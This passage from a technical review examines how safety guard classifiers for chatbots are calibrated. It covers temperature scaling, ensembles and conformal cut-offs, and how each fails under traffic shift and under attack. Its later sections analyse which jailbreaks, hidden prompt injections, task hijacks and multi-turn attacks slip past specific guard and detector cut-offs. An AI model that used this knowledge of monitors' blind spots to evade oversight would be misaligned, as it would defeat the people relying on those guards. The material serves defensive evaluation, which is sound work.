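| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 30.4% | 24.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 42.7% | 30.0% |

Choosing items by agreement was only slightly better than choosing them at random. Five answers allow only three levels of agreement, so large groups of items are also tied.

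Resampling could do more for a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, because the reasoning can differ between runs. But in Na's test of GuardReasoner-VL, two runs disagreed on only 2.5% of texts and 7.8% of images. Five runs are at most 2.5 times as likely as two to include a disagreement, so they would disagree on at most about 6% of texts and 20% of images.

Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, is wrong on 15.3% of text cases, and its F1 on text responses is close to GuardReasoner-VL's. If the two guards have similar error rates, GuardReasoner-VL would repeat at least three-fifths of its text mistakes in all five runs. The operator would catch the other two-fifths only if every disagreement between runs involved a mistake.

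### Averaging a reasoned and a direct score

A more promising ensemble runs one model in two different ways. Chegini and colleagues averaged the score that a model gives after writing an argument with the score it gives immediately, weighting both equally. They tested the average on hallucination detection, where the model checks whether a reference text supports an answer, and not on safety classification. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B caught these percentages of unsupported answers at a 1% false-positive rate:

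| Direct score | Score after reasoning | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 26.6% | 70.6% | 79.2% |

The average also matched or beat the better of the two scores on the other hallucination datasets.

Saturation offers a likely explanation. Suppose the reasoned score r is always 0 or 1, while the direct score d varies. The average is then

(r + d) / 2

The average lies between 0.5 and 1 if the reasoning ends in "unsafe", and between 0 and 0.5 otherwise. The reasoning gives the more accurate verdict, and it decides which half a message falls in. The direct score still carries information, so it can rank the messages within each half. On CovidQA, reasoning alone wrongly flagged 2.4% of the supported answers at the default cut-off, so the direct score only had to help remove a little over half of these false alarms to bring the rate down to 1%.

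By the same arithmetic, the average falls between 0.25 and 0.75 exactly when the two ways of running the model disagree, which makes that range a natural band for review. But the band misses every mistake that the model makes both ways. Suppose a model wrongly flags 1,000 safe messages without reasoning. With reasoning, it clears 600 of them but wrongly flags 100 others, leaving 500 false alarms. It flags 400 of those 500 both ways, so a fully saturated reasoned score would put their average above 0.75, outside the band. The band would contain the other 100 false alarms and the 600 safe messages that reasoning had already cleared.

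An operator could extend the band above 0.75 in small steps, since the direct score still varies there. It is unclear whether this would find many mistakes on safety traffic. Reasoning was the stronger method on CovidQA at a strict false-positive rate but the weaker one on the safety benchmarks, so weighting the two methods equally may not be the best choice.

### How Qwen3Guard got its third label

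Qwen3Guard's developers used disagreement between models to create training labels instead of measuring it on every message. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, they started with about 1.19 million examples, which people or earlier Qwen models had labelled. They then created the "controversial" label as follows:

1. Split the training data into two halves.
2. On one half, train a strict model and a loose model, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples.
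3. Have both models label the other half, and mark an example "controversial" if they conflict.
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

The developers then used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help correct the labels. The report contradicts itself about how to make a model strict. It first says that doubling the share of safe examples made a model more permissive, but then says that the strict model had extra safe examples. The first statement is more plausible, because training on more safe examples makes a model more likely to label an input safe.

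The developers compared versions of the 4-billion-parameter guard trained with and without the third label. These are the averages of their F1 scores over seven prompt benchmarks and seven response benchmarks, before the correction by the larger model:

| | Two labels | Third label, strict mode | Third label, loose mode | Better mode on each benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 | 89.4 |
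| Responses | 82.2 | 83.1 | 81.1 | 83.4 |

Neither mode beats the two-label guard on average at classifying prompts. The improvement comes from choosing the better mode for each benchmark after seeing the results. Loose mode raised F1 from 71.1 to 80.9 on ToxicChat, which has a permissive policy, but lowered it from 86.1 to 75.3 on the stricter Aegis benchmark. The third label is therefore useful to an operator who knows how strict their policy is.

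It is less clear whether the label helps reviewers find mistakes. The strict and loose models learned from the same examples in different proportions, so they probably differ mainly in where they draw the line. If so, their disagreements would mark messages between the two lines, much as a middle band on a single score does. A harmful message that both models classify as safe still gets the "safe" label. F1 scores also don't measure how many messages would get the label, or what share of the guard's mistakes those messages would include.

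### Whether the extra passes are worth it

Running five guards of the same size takes about five times as much compute as running one, but the time per pass varies widely between guards. On Na's hardware, GuardReasoner-VL took 10.1 seconds per verdict and ResponseGuard took 0.068 seconds. Five passes in a row would take 51 seconds with the reasoning guard and about a third of a second with a guard like ResponseGuard. Adding reasoning to a direct guard would make it about 150 times slower, while a guard that already reasons can add a direct score in almost no extra time.

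Small guards make larger ensembles practical. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) describes LeanGuard, a guard with 395 million parameters that performed about as well as a far larger reasoning model. Five guards of that size would have about 2 billion parameters in total, fewer than GuardReasoner-VL alone. By Kohli's formula, though, going from five members to nine would add little more than a fifth of a vote.

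A more accurate second model may help more than several extra models. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the activity of both models in a pair to find false statements that both had accepted. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.82. More accurate probes, trained only to recognise true statements, reached 0.90 on the same statements. When two probes agreed, the confidence of the less certain one was also informative, with an AUROC of up to 0.77. Operators should therefore store each model's log-odds as well as its vote.

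Before adding a second guard, an operator can run it on the first guard's confident mistakes that random audits have found. If the second guard disagrees with the first on 40 of 100 such mistakes, reviewing disagreements would expose about 40% of them. The operator should also run both guards on a day's traffic to count the disagreements. If they disagree on 5% of a million daily messages, reviewers would have 50,000 messages to check each day.

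Distillation avoids most of the computation needed to keep running an ensemble. The developer runs the ensemble once over a large set of messages, then trains a single guard to reproduce its average scores. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest this option for systems with limited memory. If three of five members classify a message as unsafe, the new guard trains on a soft label of 0.6, so it can learn intermediate scores even from saturated members. But when all the members make the same mistake, the guard learns that mistake from a label of 0 or 1. The operator also can no longer see which member gave a different score from the rest.

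## Do the fixes hold when ordinary traffic changes?

Temperatures and cut-offs often stop working when traffic changes, even if nobody is trying to fool the guard. Traffic can change because users bring up new topics or write in new languages, a company launches a product, or a new chatbot starts writing the answers. Refitting on as few as 100 newly labelled messages helps. In tests on images, ensembles work better than temperature scaling when the data changes, but their advantage on text is much less certain.

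### Three kinds of change

The share of unsafe messages can change while unsafe and harmless messages each look the same as before. The guard then ranks messages as well as it did before. It still misses the same share of unsafe messages and flags the same share of harmless ones, so separate conformal limits on misses and false alarms still hold. But calibrated probabilities become wrong, as they do when a guard moves from a balanced benchmark to live traffic. If the unsafe share rises from 1% to 5%, every message's odds of being unsafe rise by a factor of 5.2. An operator who knows the new share can correct the scores by adding ln 5.2, or 1.65, to the log-odds.

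An overall conformal target can fail too when the share of unsafe messages rises. Suppose a system lets 30% of unsafe messages through and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. When 1% of messages are unsafe, it makes mistakes on 1.3% of traffic, which meets a 98% target. When 5% are unsafe, it makes mistakes on 2.5% and misses the target.

The messages can also change while people would still label each one the same way, which statisticians call covariate shift. For example, a guard tuned on English questions may start to receive Thai ones. Pham and colleagues also distinguish unfamiliar subject matter from unfamiliar formats. A guard may be less accurate on unfamiliar messages, more or less confident, and worse at ranking them, so any of the fixes can fail.

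The definition of harm can also change, for example if the operator bans medical advice it used to allow. The classifier gives every message the same score as before, so the review queue stays the same size and the dashboard shows nothing unusual. But any temperature, conformal cut-off or ensemble based on the old labels still reflects the old rule, and only new labels can correct it. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that well-known studies of calibration under shift varied the inputs and not the labels, so there is less evidence about this kind of change.

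| What changes | Calibrated probabilities | Overall conformal target | Separate limits on misses and false alarms | Ranking of unsafe above safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How common harm is | Wrong until corrected | Can fail | Hold | Unchanged |
| The inputs | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Can get worse |
| What counts as harmful | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Can get worse |

These changes often happen together, and one can hide another. Kivlichan and colleagues trained their toxicity classifiers on Wikipedia comments, 9.6% of which were toxic, and tested them on news comments, 2.5% of which were toxic. An ordinary BERT classifier's AUROC fell from 0.97 on Wikipedia to 0.78 on the news comments, even though its accuracy rose from 92.3% to 96.3%. Calling every news comment harmless would have been 97.5% accurate. The best review strategy also changed. As the review queue grew, reviewing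 the comments with the highest toxicity scores began to find more mistakes than reviewing the uncertain ones, and this happened at a smaller queue size on the news comments than on Wikipedia.

### The founding experiment

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of calibration methods on shifted data. They trained networks on ordinary data, fitted a temperature on held-out data from the same source, and tested the networks on increasingly altered inputs. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They compared temperature scaling with ensembles of ten networks, dropout (which switches off random parts of one network and averages several runs), and several other methods.

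When the distortion was mild, all the methods had similarly low calibration errors. As it grew stronger, the error of the temperature-scaled networks rose sharply, and ensembles did best. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better than the originals on strongly distorted images, so the ensembles' advantage didn't come from size alone.

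The researchers also trained a network to predict clicks on online ads, using 37 million examples, and then replaced a growing share of the ads' features with random values. In this test, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no adjustment. They also trained LSTMs, an older type of language network, to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics and then gave them posts from ten other topics. No available answer was correct, so a good model should have become less certain. Only the ensembles consistently did, and temperature scaling made little difference.

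Ensembles weren't always the best method. Stochastic variational inference did best on handwritten digits, but the researchers had trouble getting it to work on larger datasets. Dropout overtook ensembles on the ad data once more than 60% of the features were random. Every method, including ensembles, got worse as the shift grew.

Temperature scaling can leave a guard miscalibrated when its accuracy changes but its log-odds don't. The guard in the earlier example had log-odds of 10 for every label, an accuracy of 90% and a best temperature of 4.55. If its accuracy falls to 75% on new messages, its scaled confidence is still 90%, which is 15 points too high. The right temperature would now be 10/ln 3, or 9.1. The old temperature still helps somewhat, since the unscaled confidence would be 25 points too high. But on messages where the guard is right 99.9% of the time, the old temperature makes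 calibration worse, because it leaves the guard 10 points underconfident.

An ensemble doesn't depend on a single number fitted to old data. Its members may agree on familiar messages but disagree on unfamiliar ones, and that disagreement lowers the average confidence without refitting.

### Whether later tests agree

Later studies support the finding about temperature scaling. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested classifiers of satellite images. On cloudy images, one group of models had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 40.0% without scaling and 40.3% with a temperature fitted on clear images. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on one collection of chest X-rays and applied them to another. The ECE improved slightly at best, and confidence in wrong answers rose in all four combinations of model and disease. The fitted temperatures were below 1, so they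 made the scores more extreme.

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, tested BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on three language tasks. Temperature scaling worked on text like the training data. Label smoothing, which means training with a target such as 0.9 for the correct label instead of 1, helped on less familiar text. An operator who uses someone else's guard can't add label smoothing, because it has to be done during training.

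The advantage of ensembles is less certain on text. On the news comments, Kivlichan and colleagues' ensemble of ten BERT classifiers had an AUROC of 0.785, compared with 0.780 for a single classifier. On a measure of how well each method's uncertainty identified its own mistakes, where higher is better, the ensemble scored 0.348, the single classifier 0.358 and dropout 0.371. Training a single classifier with a loss that gives less weight to easy examples raised its AUROC to 0.801, a larger gain than the ensemble's. With reviewers included, however, an ensemble trained with that loss had the best overall result on the news comments.

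Ovadia and colleagues trained their LSTMs from scratch, so their text result may not carry over to guards, which are fine-tuned pretrained models. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) found that on unfamiliar text, the uncertainty of fine-tuned pretrained models predicted their errors less reliably than the uncertainty of LSTM-based models did. More training data made the pretrained models' uncertainty on such text less reliable, possibly because fine-tuning erases features that would have indicated uncertainty. Members of a guard ensemble usually share pretrained weights, so they may become confident about the same unfamiliar messages. None of these studies tested an ensemble of guards.

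### One temperature for every dataset

Liu and colleagues tested whether a temperature fitted on one safety benchmark works on others. They fitted a temperature for each guard on the 450 prompts in XSTest and used it on every benchmark. The published averages for prompts include XSTest, which makes the method look better than it is, so the last column excludes it.

| Guard | Average ECE on all seven prompt sets | Average ECE without XSTest |
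|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% → 26.3% | 29.8% → 29.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% → 22.2% | 24.7% → 24.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% → 16.1% | 16.5% → 16.9% |
| Aegis, defensive | 22.7% → 22.8% | 22.6% → 23.5% |
| Aegis, permissive | 22.0% → 21.7% | 22.5% → 23.5% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% → 14.0% | 16.0% → 15.6% |

On the six sets not used for fitting, three guards improved by less than a point and three got worse. Most of the original Llama Guard's apparent improvement came from XSTest, where its ECE fell from 20.5% to 9.4%.

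The same temperatures worked better on chatbots' responses. Average ECE fell for eight of the nine guards, for example from 22.7% to 19.4% for the original Llama Guard. MD-Judge's average rose from 11.4% to 14.5%, with increases on all four response sets. MD-Judge wasn't overconfident before scaling, so the temperature probably made it underconfident. Liu and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling is effective even when the fitting data come from elsewhere, but their results support this only for responses, not for prompts.

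An appendix to their paper compares these temperatures with the ones fitted on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's own training set. The table shows how much each temperature changed the ECE on the WildGuardMix test set, in percentage points:

| Guard | Prompts: XSTest temperature | Prompts: WildGuardMix temperature | Responses: XSTest temperature | Responses: WildGuardMix temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
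| Llama Guard | −2.6 | −8.7 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| Llama Guard 2 | −0.8 | −6.9 | +0.8 | −3.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | −0.1 | −4.1 | +1.9 | −2.5 |

In every case, 100 examples from the right source were worth more than 450 from another.

*Baszta* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a Polish safety classifier. An early version, calibrated with Platt scaling and isotonic regression on the original data, had an average F1 of only about 0.22 on text from a new source. For a later version, fitting temperatures and cut-offs on 172 examples from the new source raised average F1 on another 348 examples from 0.603 to 0.699. The paper credits temperature scaling, but a temperature can't reorder the scores, so the gain must come from better-placed cut-offs.

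### A new chatbot behind the same guard

An operator can unintentionally change a guard's inputs by switching chatbots. Liu and colleagues tested guards on ten chatbots' responses to jailbreak attempts. The table shows each guard's lowest and highest ECE and which chatbot wrote the responses in each case.

| Guard | Lowest ECE | Highest ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 10.5% (Llama 2) | 49.4% (Solar) |
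| Llama Guard 2 | 5.8% (Qwen) | 39.4% (Zephyr) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 17.1% (Qwen) | 36.5% (Koala) |
| HarmBench classifier, Mistral version | 3.0% (Qwen) | 30.1% (Solar) |
| MD-Judge | 14.4% (Qwen) | 26.2% (Koala) |
| WildGuard | 9.2% (Qwen) | 37.3% (Koala) |

Each chatbot contributed only 33 to 69 responses, so chance accounts for part of the spread. ECE also differed between commercial chatbots in a further test. The original Llama Guard's was 39.1% on responses from GPT-3.5 and 0.0% on those from GPT-4, which mostly gave clear refusals that are easy to classify.

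Liu and colleagues suspect that guards perform poorly when their developers train them on responses from a single model. Meta trained Llama Guard on responses from its own models, while WildGuard and the two HarmBench classifiers were trained on a wider mix. Those three had the lowest average ECEs across the ten chatbots, at 19% to 20%. But their ECEs still varied by 20 to 28 points between chatbots, so varied training data didn't make their calibration stable.

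### Cut-offs set on tidy prompts

Cut-offs can fail in the same way as temperatures. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a chatbot's safeguards) on each of four chatbots, for 20 combinations. Four of the detectors use the chatbot's internal activity, and the fifth measures how unusual a prompt's wording is. This part of the study measured false alarms on harmless prompts.

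The researchers set each cut-off to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied the same cut-offs to harmless prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. A detector called MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the prompts from ToxicChat, depending on the chatbot. On WildChat, another collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations flagged more than 5%.

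With a sample of only 200, chance alone could push the true rate to about 9%, but most of the results were higher. MTK raised fewer false alarms when the researchers set its cut-off on equally small samples of ToxicChat, so the main cause was the kind of prompt rather than the sample size.

Setting the cut-off on real prompts brought MTK's false-alarm rate on ToxicChat back to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But with Llama 2 as the chatbot, its average detection rate across twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0%, because the earlier rate had depended on far more false alarms than the operator had agreed to. Cut-offs set on one collection of real prompts worked imperfectly on the other, but better than cut-offs set on Dolly.

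### What conformal prediction loses

The conformal guarantee relies on a new message's nonconformity score being equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores. If new messages are harder for the guard to classify, their scores rank near the top more often. A cut-off above 95% of the calibration scores might then be above only 85% of the new ones.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a limit on this loss. The operator gives each calibration message i a weight w_i between 0 and 1, chosen in advance, and uses a weighted cut-off. Then

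loss of label coverage ≤ Σ w_i d_i / (1 + Σ w_i)

Here d_i measures how much the joint distribution of all the messages would change, in total variation distance, if message i and the new message swapped places. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the messages are independent, d_i is at most 2D_i − D_i², where D_i is the total variation distance between the distributions of message i and the new message.

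Suppose an operator has 1,000 calibration messages. The oldest 800 date from before a product launch, and their distribution is 0.2 away from that of current traffic, so d_i is at most 0.36 for those messages and 0 for the newest 200. With equal weights, label coverage could fall by up to 800 × 0.36 / 1,001, or about 29 percentage points. If the weights shrink by 1% with each older message, they add up to about 99, and the oldest 800 messages account for 13 of that. Coverage could then fall by at most 13 × 0.36 / 100, or about 5 percentage points.

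*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also recommends giving recent data more weight. In Barber and colleagues' test on Australian electricity data, ordinary conformal prediction fell well below its 90% target for a long stretch, while their weighted version stayed close to it.

The weighting makes the 1,000 messages only about as informative as 200 equally weighted ones. The new message counts for 1/(1 + 99) of the total weight, so any target above 99% gives every message both labels and sends it to review. Operators also can't calculate the bound exactly, because they don't know the distances. But the bound is a worst case, and a tighter version counts only changes that affect the nonconformity scores, so a new topic does no damage if the guard handles it exactly as it handled the old ones.

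### Reweighting old messages to resemble new ones

Recency weights don't require the operator to know what has changed. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed that an operator who does know can restore the guarantee in full, provided that people would still label each message the same way. The weight of a message x is the ratio of its probability in new traffic to its probability in the calibration data:

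w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

The researchers tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a coverage target of 90%. Over 5,000 trials, ordinary conformal prediction covered an average of 82.2% of the shifted data. Using the true weights raised average coverage to 90.8%, and using estimated weights raised it to 91.0%.

The method works poorly when the old data contain few messages like the new ones. Suppose 10 of an operator's 1,000 calibration messages are in Thai, and half of new traffic is. If nothing else has changed, each Thai message gets a weight of 0.5/0.01, or 50, and each of the others gets 0.5/0.99, or about 0.5. Tibshirani and colleagues use a standard formula for the number of equally weighted messages that would be as informative:

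effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Here the effective sample size is 1,000² / 25,250, or about 40. Almost everything depends on the guard's scores for ten messages. A new Thai message carries 50/1,050, or 4.8%, of the total weight, so any target above 95.2% sends every Thai message to review. If the calibration set had no Thai messages, the weight would be infinite.

The operator rarely knows the weights and has to estimate them, usually by training a classifier to tell old messages from new ones, which needs no safety labels. If the classifier gives a message a probability p̂ of being new, its weight is p̂/(1 − p̂). With one type of classifier, Tibshirani and colleagues got probabilities of exactly 1 in about 2% of cases, which made the weights infinite. They therefore kept all probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99.

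The weights are the classifier's odds, so this repair is also vulnerable to saturation. If a fine-tuned language model gives a message log-odds of 12 in favour of "new", the message gets a weight of about 160,000 and dominates the calibration set.

*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) proposes capping the weights and leaving new inputs uncorrected if they have no close match in the calibration data. In tests on predicting the properties of molecules, this reduced the gap between actual and promised coverage by more than half compared with existing methods. The guarantee doesn't apply to the unmatched inputs, though. A safety operator could send those messages to review, but after a product launch there may be too many to read.

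Barber and colleagues also point out that when traffic hasn't changed, the original guarantee holds with fixed recency weights but not with weights estimated from the data.

### A review queue that grows overnight

Even a slight shift can overwhelm reviewers if the guard gives many messages scores close to a cut-off. For example, suppose two hypothetical guards each screen a million messages a day, nearly all harmless, and each guard's log-odds for harmless messages follow a bell curve. The spread guard's curve is centred at −7 with a standard deviation of 2. The packed guard's is centred at −12 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so a dashboard shows nearly all of its scores as 0.000. The operator sets each guard's lower cut-off so that 5,000 messages a day score above it and go to review, not counting the few that the guard blocks.

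Now suppose that users start phrasing things a little differently, which moves the log-odds of every message by the same amount:

| Change in log-odds | Spread guard: messages in review | Packed guard: messages in review |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2,400 | 170 |
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| +0.25 | 7,100 | 19,000 |
| +0.5 | 10,000 | 57,500 |
| +1 | 19,000 | 282,000 |

A rise of 0.5 in the log-odds doubles the spread guard's queue but makes the packed guard's more than eleven times as long. The packed guard's typical score rises only from 0.000006 to 0.00001, which no dashboard would show. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because it shrinks the spread of the log-odds and the shift by the same factor, so the same messages cross the cut-off at any temperature.

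Shifts like this are plausible. *Guarding the Meaning* found that paraphrasing a sentence without changing its meaning can change a guard's score, and that smaller guards are less consistent. Tehabsim and colleagues observed scores packed closely together. With Llama 2 as the chatbot, MTK detected 11.4% of one kind of jailbreak at a cut-off that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts. At a slightly lower cut-off, which flagged 7.6% of harmless prompts, it detected every jailbreak of that kind, and hundreds of prompts had scores between the two cut-offs.

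An operator can keep the review queue at a fixed length by sending reviewers the 5,000 highest-scoring messages below the blocking cut-off each day. This works only if the messages' log-odds still differ, since otherwise the operator has to choose among tied messages at random. A fixed queue also doesn't limit how many unsafe messages are missed. If unsafe messages become ten times as common, reviewers still see 5,000 messages a day, and more unsafe messages may get through unread.

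## Do the fixes hold against people trying to get past the classifier?

The fixes mostly don't hold. Temperature scaling barely helps, and conformal guarantees hold only while attackers behave as they did when the operator set the cut-offs. A new cut-off can catch more attacks if the classifier still scores them above harmless messages, but some detectors no longer score them that way.

### Why attackers differ from ordinary traffic

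When ordinary users change topic or language, some of their messages score higher than before and some lower, but an attacker looks specifically for harmful messages that score low. A harmful message in the review band has probably failed, because someone will read it, so the attacker needs a score below the lower cut-off. That would be a confident miss, and misses that are rare in ordinary traffic can be common among attacks.

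A limit on the miss rate per message also gives little protection when an attacker can try again. Suppose a conformal cut-off lets 5% of harmful messages through, and an attacker sends different versions of the same request. If the outcomes were independent, 20 versions would give a 64% chance of at least one success, and 50 versions a 92% chance. Real outcomes aren't independent, since a guard that catches one version will often catch the next, but attackers also learn from each refusal.

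### Calibration on jailbreaks

Liu and colleagues tested guards on HarmBench prompts that various jailbreak methods had disguised, and on the chatbots' responses to them. The table shows the ECE of the six guards that can judge both, before and after temperature scaling:

| Guard | ECE on prompts | ECE on responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 69.3% → 65.6% | 30.8% → 30.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 59.6% → 57.6% | 24.4% → 13.7% |
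| Llama Guard 3 | 46.2% → 44.5% | 20.8% → 8.8% |
| Aegis, defensive | 40.4% → 40.8% | 21.5% → 21.8% |
| Aegis, permissive | 54.4% → 51.9% | 12.1% → 16.7% |
| WildGuard | 34.9% → 34.3% | 13.1% → 10.4% |

Temperature scaling only lowered the average ECE on prompts from 50.8% to 49.1%. (The paper's averages, 54.0% and 52.1%, seem to leave out WildGuard.) All six guards were better calibrated on responses than on prompts. Liu and colleagues suspect, plausibly, that jailbreaks change prompts more than they change responses, since a disguised request can still lead to an openly harmful answer.

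An ECE of 69.3% means that at least 39% of the original Llama Guard's labels were wrong. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Because confidence is never below 50%, the gap is at most 50 points for a correct label and 100 for a wrong one. Temperature scaling can't correct any of the wrong labels.

WildGuard is a stranger case. Its F1 on the same prompts was 92.8%, and the highest error rate that an F1 of F allows is

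2(1 − F) / (2 − F)

which is 13.4% here. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate, so at least 21.5 of the 34.9 points must come from underconfidence. By the same reasoning, WildGuard's average confidence was at most 79%, although it gave most WildGuardMix prompts more than 90%. Liu and colleagues present this result as a reason to doubt the guard. For an operator who wants a review band it would be fairly good news, because many jailbreaks would have landed in the band. But temperature scaling normally makes an underconfident guard worse, and WildGuard's ECE fell slightly, so the two published figures may not belong together.

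### Old cut-offs on new attacks

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three small classifiers that detect prompt injections: one from the company ProtectAI and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. A fourth detector was a general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-7B, acting as a judge. Biswas set each cut-off to flag 1% of a set of harmless prompts, then kept it unchanged on five test sets. One of the five contains only harmless prompts. These are the shares of attacks that each detector missed on the other four:

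| Attack | ProtectAI | Prompt Guard 86M | Prompt Guard 22M | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection sent directly | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% | 31.2% |
| Scams or misinformation hidden in a document | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% | 46.7% |
| Change of task hidden in a document | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% | 80.5% |
| Jailbreak | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% | 8.1% |

The third row covers "hijacks", hidden instructions that make a chatbot do something other than its task, such as answering in another language. These instructions contain nothing openly harmful.

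Many of the missed attacks would have worked. Biswas ran the hidden injections on two small Qwen chatbots with no other defence, and just over 40% succeeded. The attacks that ProtectAI and the larger Prompt Guard missed succeeded about as often as the ones they caught.

The usual calibration figure didn't show the problem. In a test of 838 documents, 60 of which contained hidden scams or misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 6.2% over all documents but 90.7% on the attacks alone. The overall figure was low mostly because attacks were rare (90.7% × 60/838 is 6.5%).

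But the 90.7% is misleading too. It means the average attack scored about 0.09, which is far too low if read as a probability, but the classifier still caught 78% of these attacks because the cut-off was 0.004.

Biswas puts most weight on severity, the average of 1 − p over the attacks that a detector missed. It was between 0.99 and 1.00 for all three classifiers, which Biswas takes as proof that they are nearly certain when they miss an attack. But the measure largely guarantees this result, because a missed attack by definition has a p below the cut-off. The classifiers' cut-offs were between 0.004 and 0.028, so severity couldn't have been lower than 0.972, or 0.996 for the larger Prompt Guard.

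Biswas admits this and adds that the missed attacks scored only 0.001 to 0.007 on average, well below most of the cut-offs. But 99% of the harmless prompts used to set the cut-offs also scored below the cut-offs. Severity doesn't measure whether the missed attacks scored higher than most harmless messages, which reviewers need to know. Biswas also argues that sending uncertain cases to reviewers would fail because these misses don't look uncertain. That is right for a review band around 0.5, but a band just below 0.004 could still work if the classifier ranks attacks above harmless messages.

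### A bad cut-off or a bad ranking

The hijacks show the difference between a cut-off in the wrong place and a ranking that has broken down. The last column gives the misses after Biswas reset each cut-off to flag 1% of the harmless documents in this test:

| Detector | AUROC | Harmless documents flagged, old cut-off | Hijacks missed, old cut-off | Hijacks missed, new cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
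| Judge | 0.909 | 0.1% | 80.5% | not tested |
| Prompt Guard 86M | 0.625 | 14.5% | 69.3% | 96.0% |
| Prompt Guard 22M | 0.585 | 2.7% | 96.7% | 100% |
| ProtectAI | 0.424 | 39.7% | 69.3% | 99.3% |

The judge usually gave hijacks higher scores than harmless documents, but most hijacks still scored below its cut-off. It flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, a tenth of what the operator had allowed, so the operator could have lowered the cut-off and caught more hijacks.

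ProtectAI's detector has an AUROC below 0.5 on hijacks, so a harmless document usually scored higher than a hijack. It flagged 31% of hijacks and 40% of harmless documents. Biswas had to raise the cut-off to 1.000 to bring false alarms down to 1%, and the detector then missed 149 of the 150 hijacks. Recalibration can't fix this if it keeps the scores in the same order. Reversing the order would raise the AUROC on hijacks to only 0.576, and would ruin the detector on jailbreaks, where its AUROC is 0.986.

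Biswas describes the judge's failure as purely a matter of the cut-off, but never tested a new one, and AUROC is weak evidence about strict cut-offs. If an operator accepts false alarms on a share f of harmless documents, then

share of attacks missed ≤ (1 − AUROC) / f

At f = 20%, the judge would miss at most 46% of hijacks. At f = 1%, the formula gives no limit. The larger Prompt Guard had a similar AUROC (0.894) on hidden scams and misinformation. With a new cut-off at 1% false alarms, it missed 68.3% of them. So a new cut-off would probably help the judge, but nobody knows how much.

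### A guarantee against multi-turn attacks

Some attackers spread a harmful request over several messages, each of which looks harmless. Conf-Guard, the system by Zhang and colleagues, sets a conformal cut-off for whole conversations:

1. Collect n conversations in which someone attacks the chatbot, and label the first unsafe answer in each.
2. Score each conversation after every answer, with lower scores for more suspicious ones.
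3. Choose the least strict cut-off that stops at least γ(n + 1) of the n conversations before the unsafe answer appears.
4. In use, hold back each answer until the system has scored it, and end the conversation the first time the score falls to the cut-off.

With 99 conversations and γ = 95%, the cut-off has to stop 95 of them in time. If a new attack is exchangeable with the 99, Conf-Guard has at least a 95% chance of stopping it in time.

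The score combines a guard's probability that the conversation contains a jailbreak with the distance between the latest message or answer and the five most similar ones in a collection of harmless examples. This distance can still vary when the guard's probability is saturated.

The researchers tested the system on attacks by people and by language models, each against an ordinary chatbot and against one that they had instructed to be compliant. They found no violation of the guarantee in 78 combinations of dataset, guard and setting. A guarantee doesn't limit false refusals, though, so they also compared success rates at the cut-off where each system refuses 5% of harmless conversations:

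| Attacker and chatbot | Attacks that beat Qwen3Guard | Attacks that beat WildGuard | Attacks that beat Conf-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, compliant chatbot | 56.2% | 62.9% | 47.2% |
| People, ordinary chatbot | 31.4% | 34.9% | 19.8% |
| Gemini model, compliant chatbot | 21.2% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT model, compliant chatbot | 9.6% | 3.8% | 3.4% |

Conf-Guard did better than either guard alone in all four rows, but human attackers got past it far more often than language models did. Against the compliant chatbot, it blocked only 52.8% of human attacks, with a margin of error of about 11 points. When the version built on WildGuard refused 15% of harmless conversations, 19.1% of these attacks still succeeded. WildGuard alone had the same attack success rate, so the extra signal no longer helped at that refusal rate. Guaranteeing that 95% of these attacks are stopped would require refusing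 even more harmless conversations.

### Attackers who change after calibration

Zhang and colleagues argue that attackers can adapt without violating exchangeability, because only whole conversations have to be exchangeable, not the messages within them. Suppose each conversation comes from an attacker drawn at random from a fixed pool, who then does everything possible to jailbreak the chatbot. The conversations are exchangeable even if the attacker changes tactics after every answer. An operator could build the calibration set this way by hiring randomly chosen testing teams.

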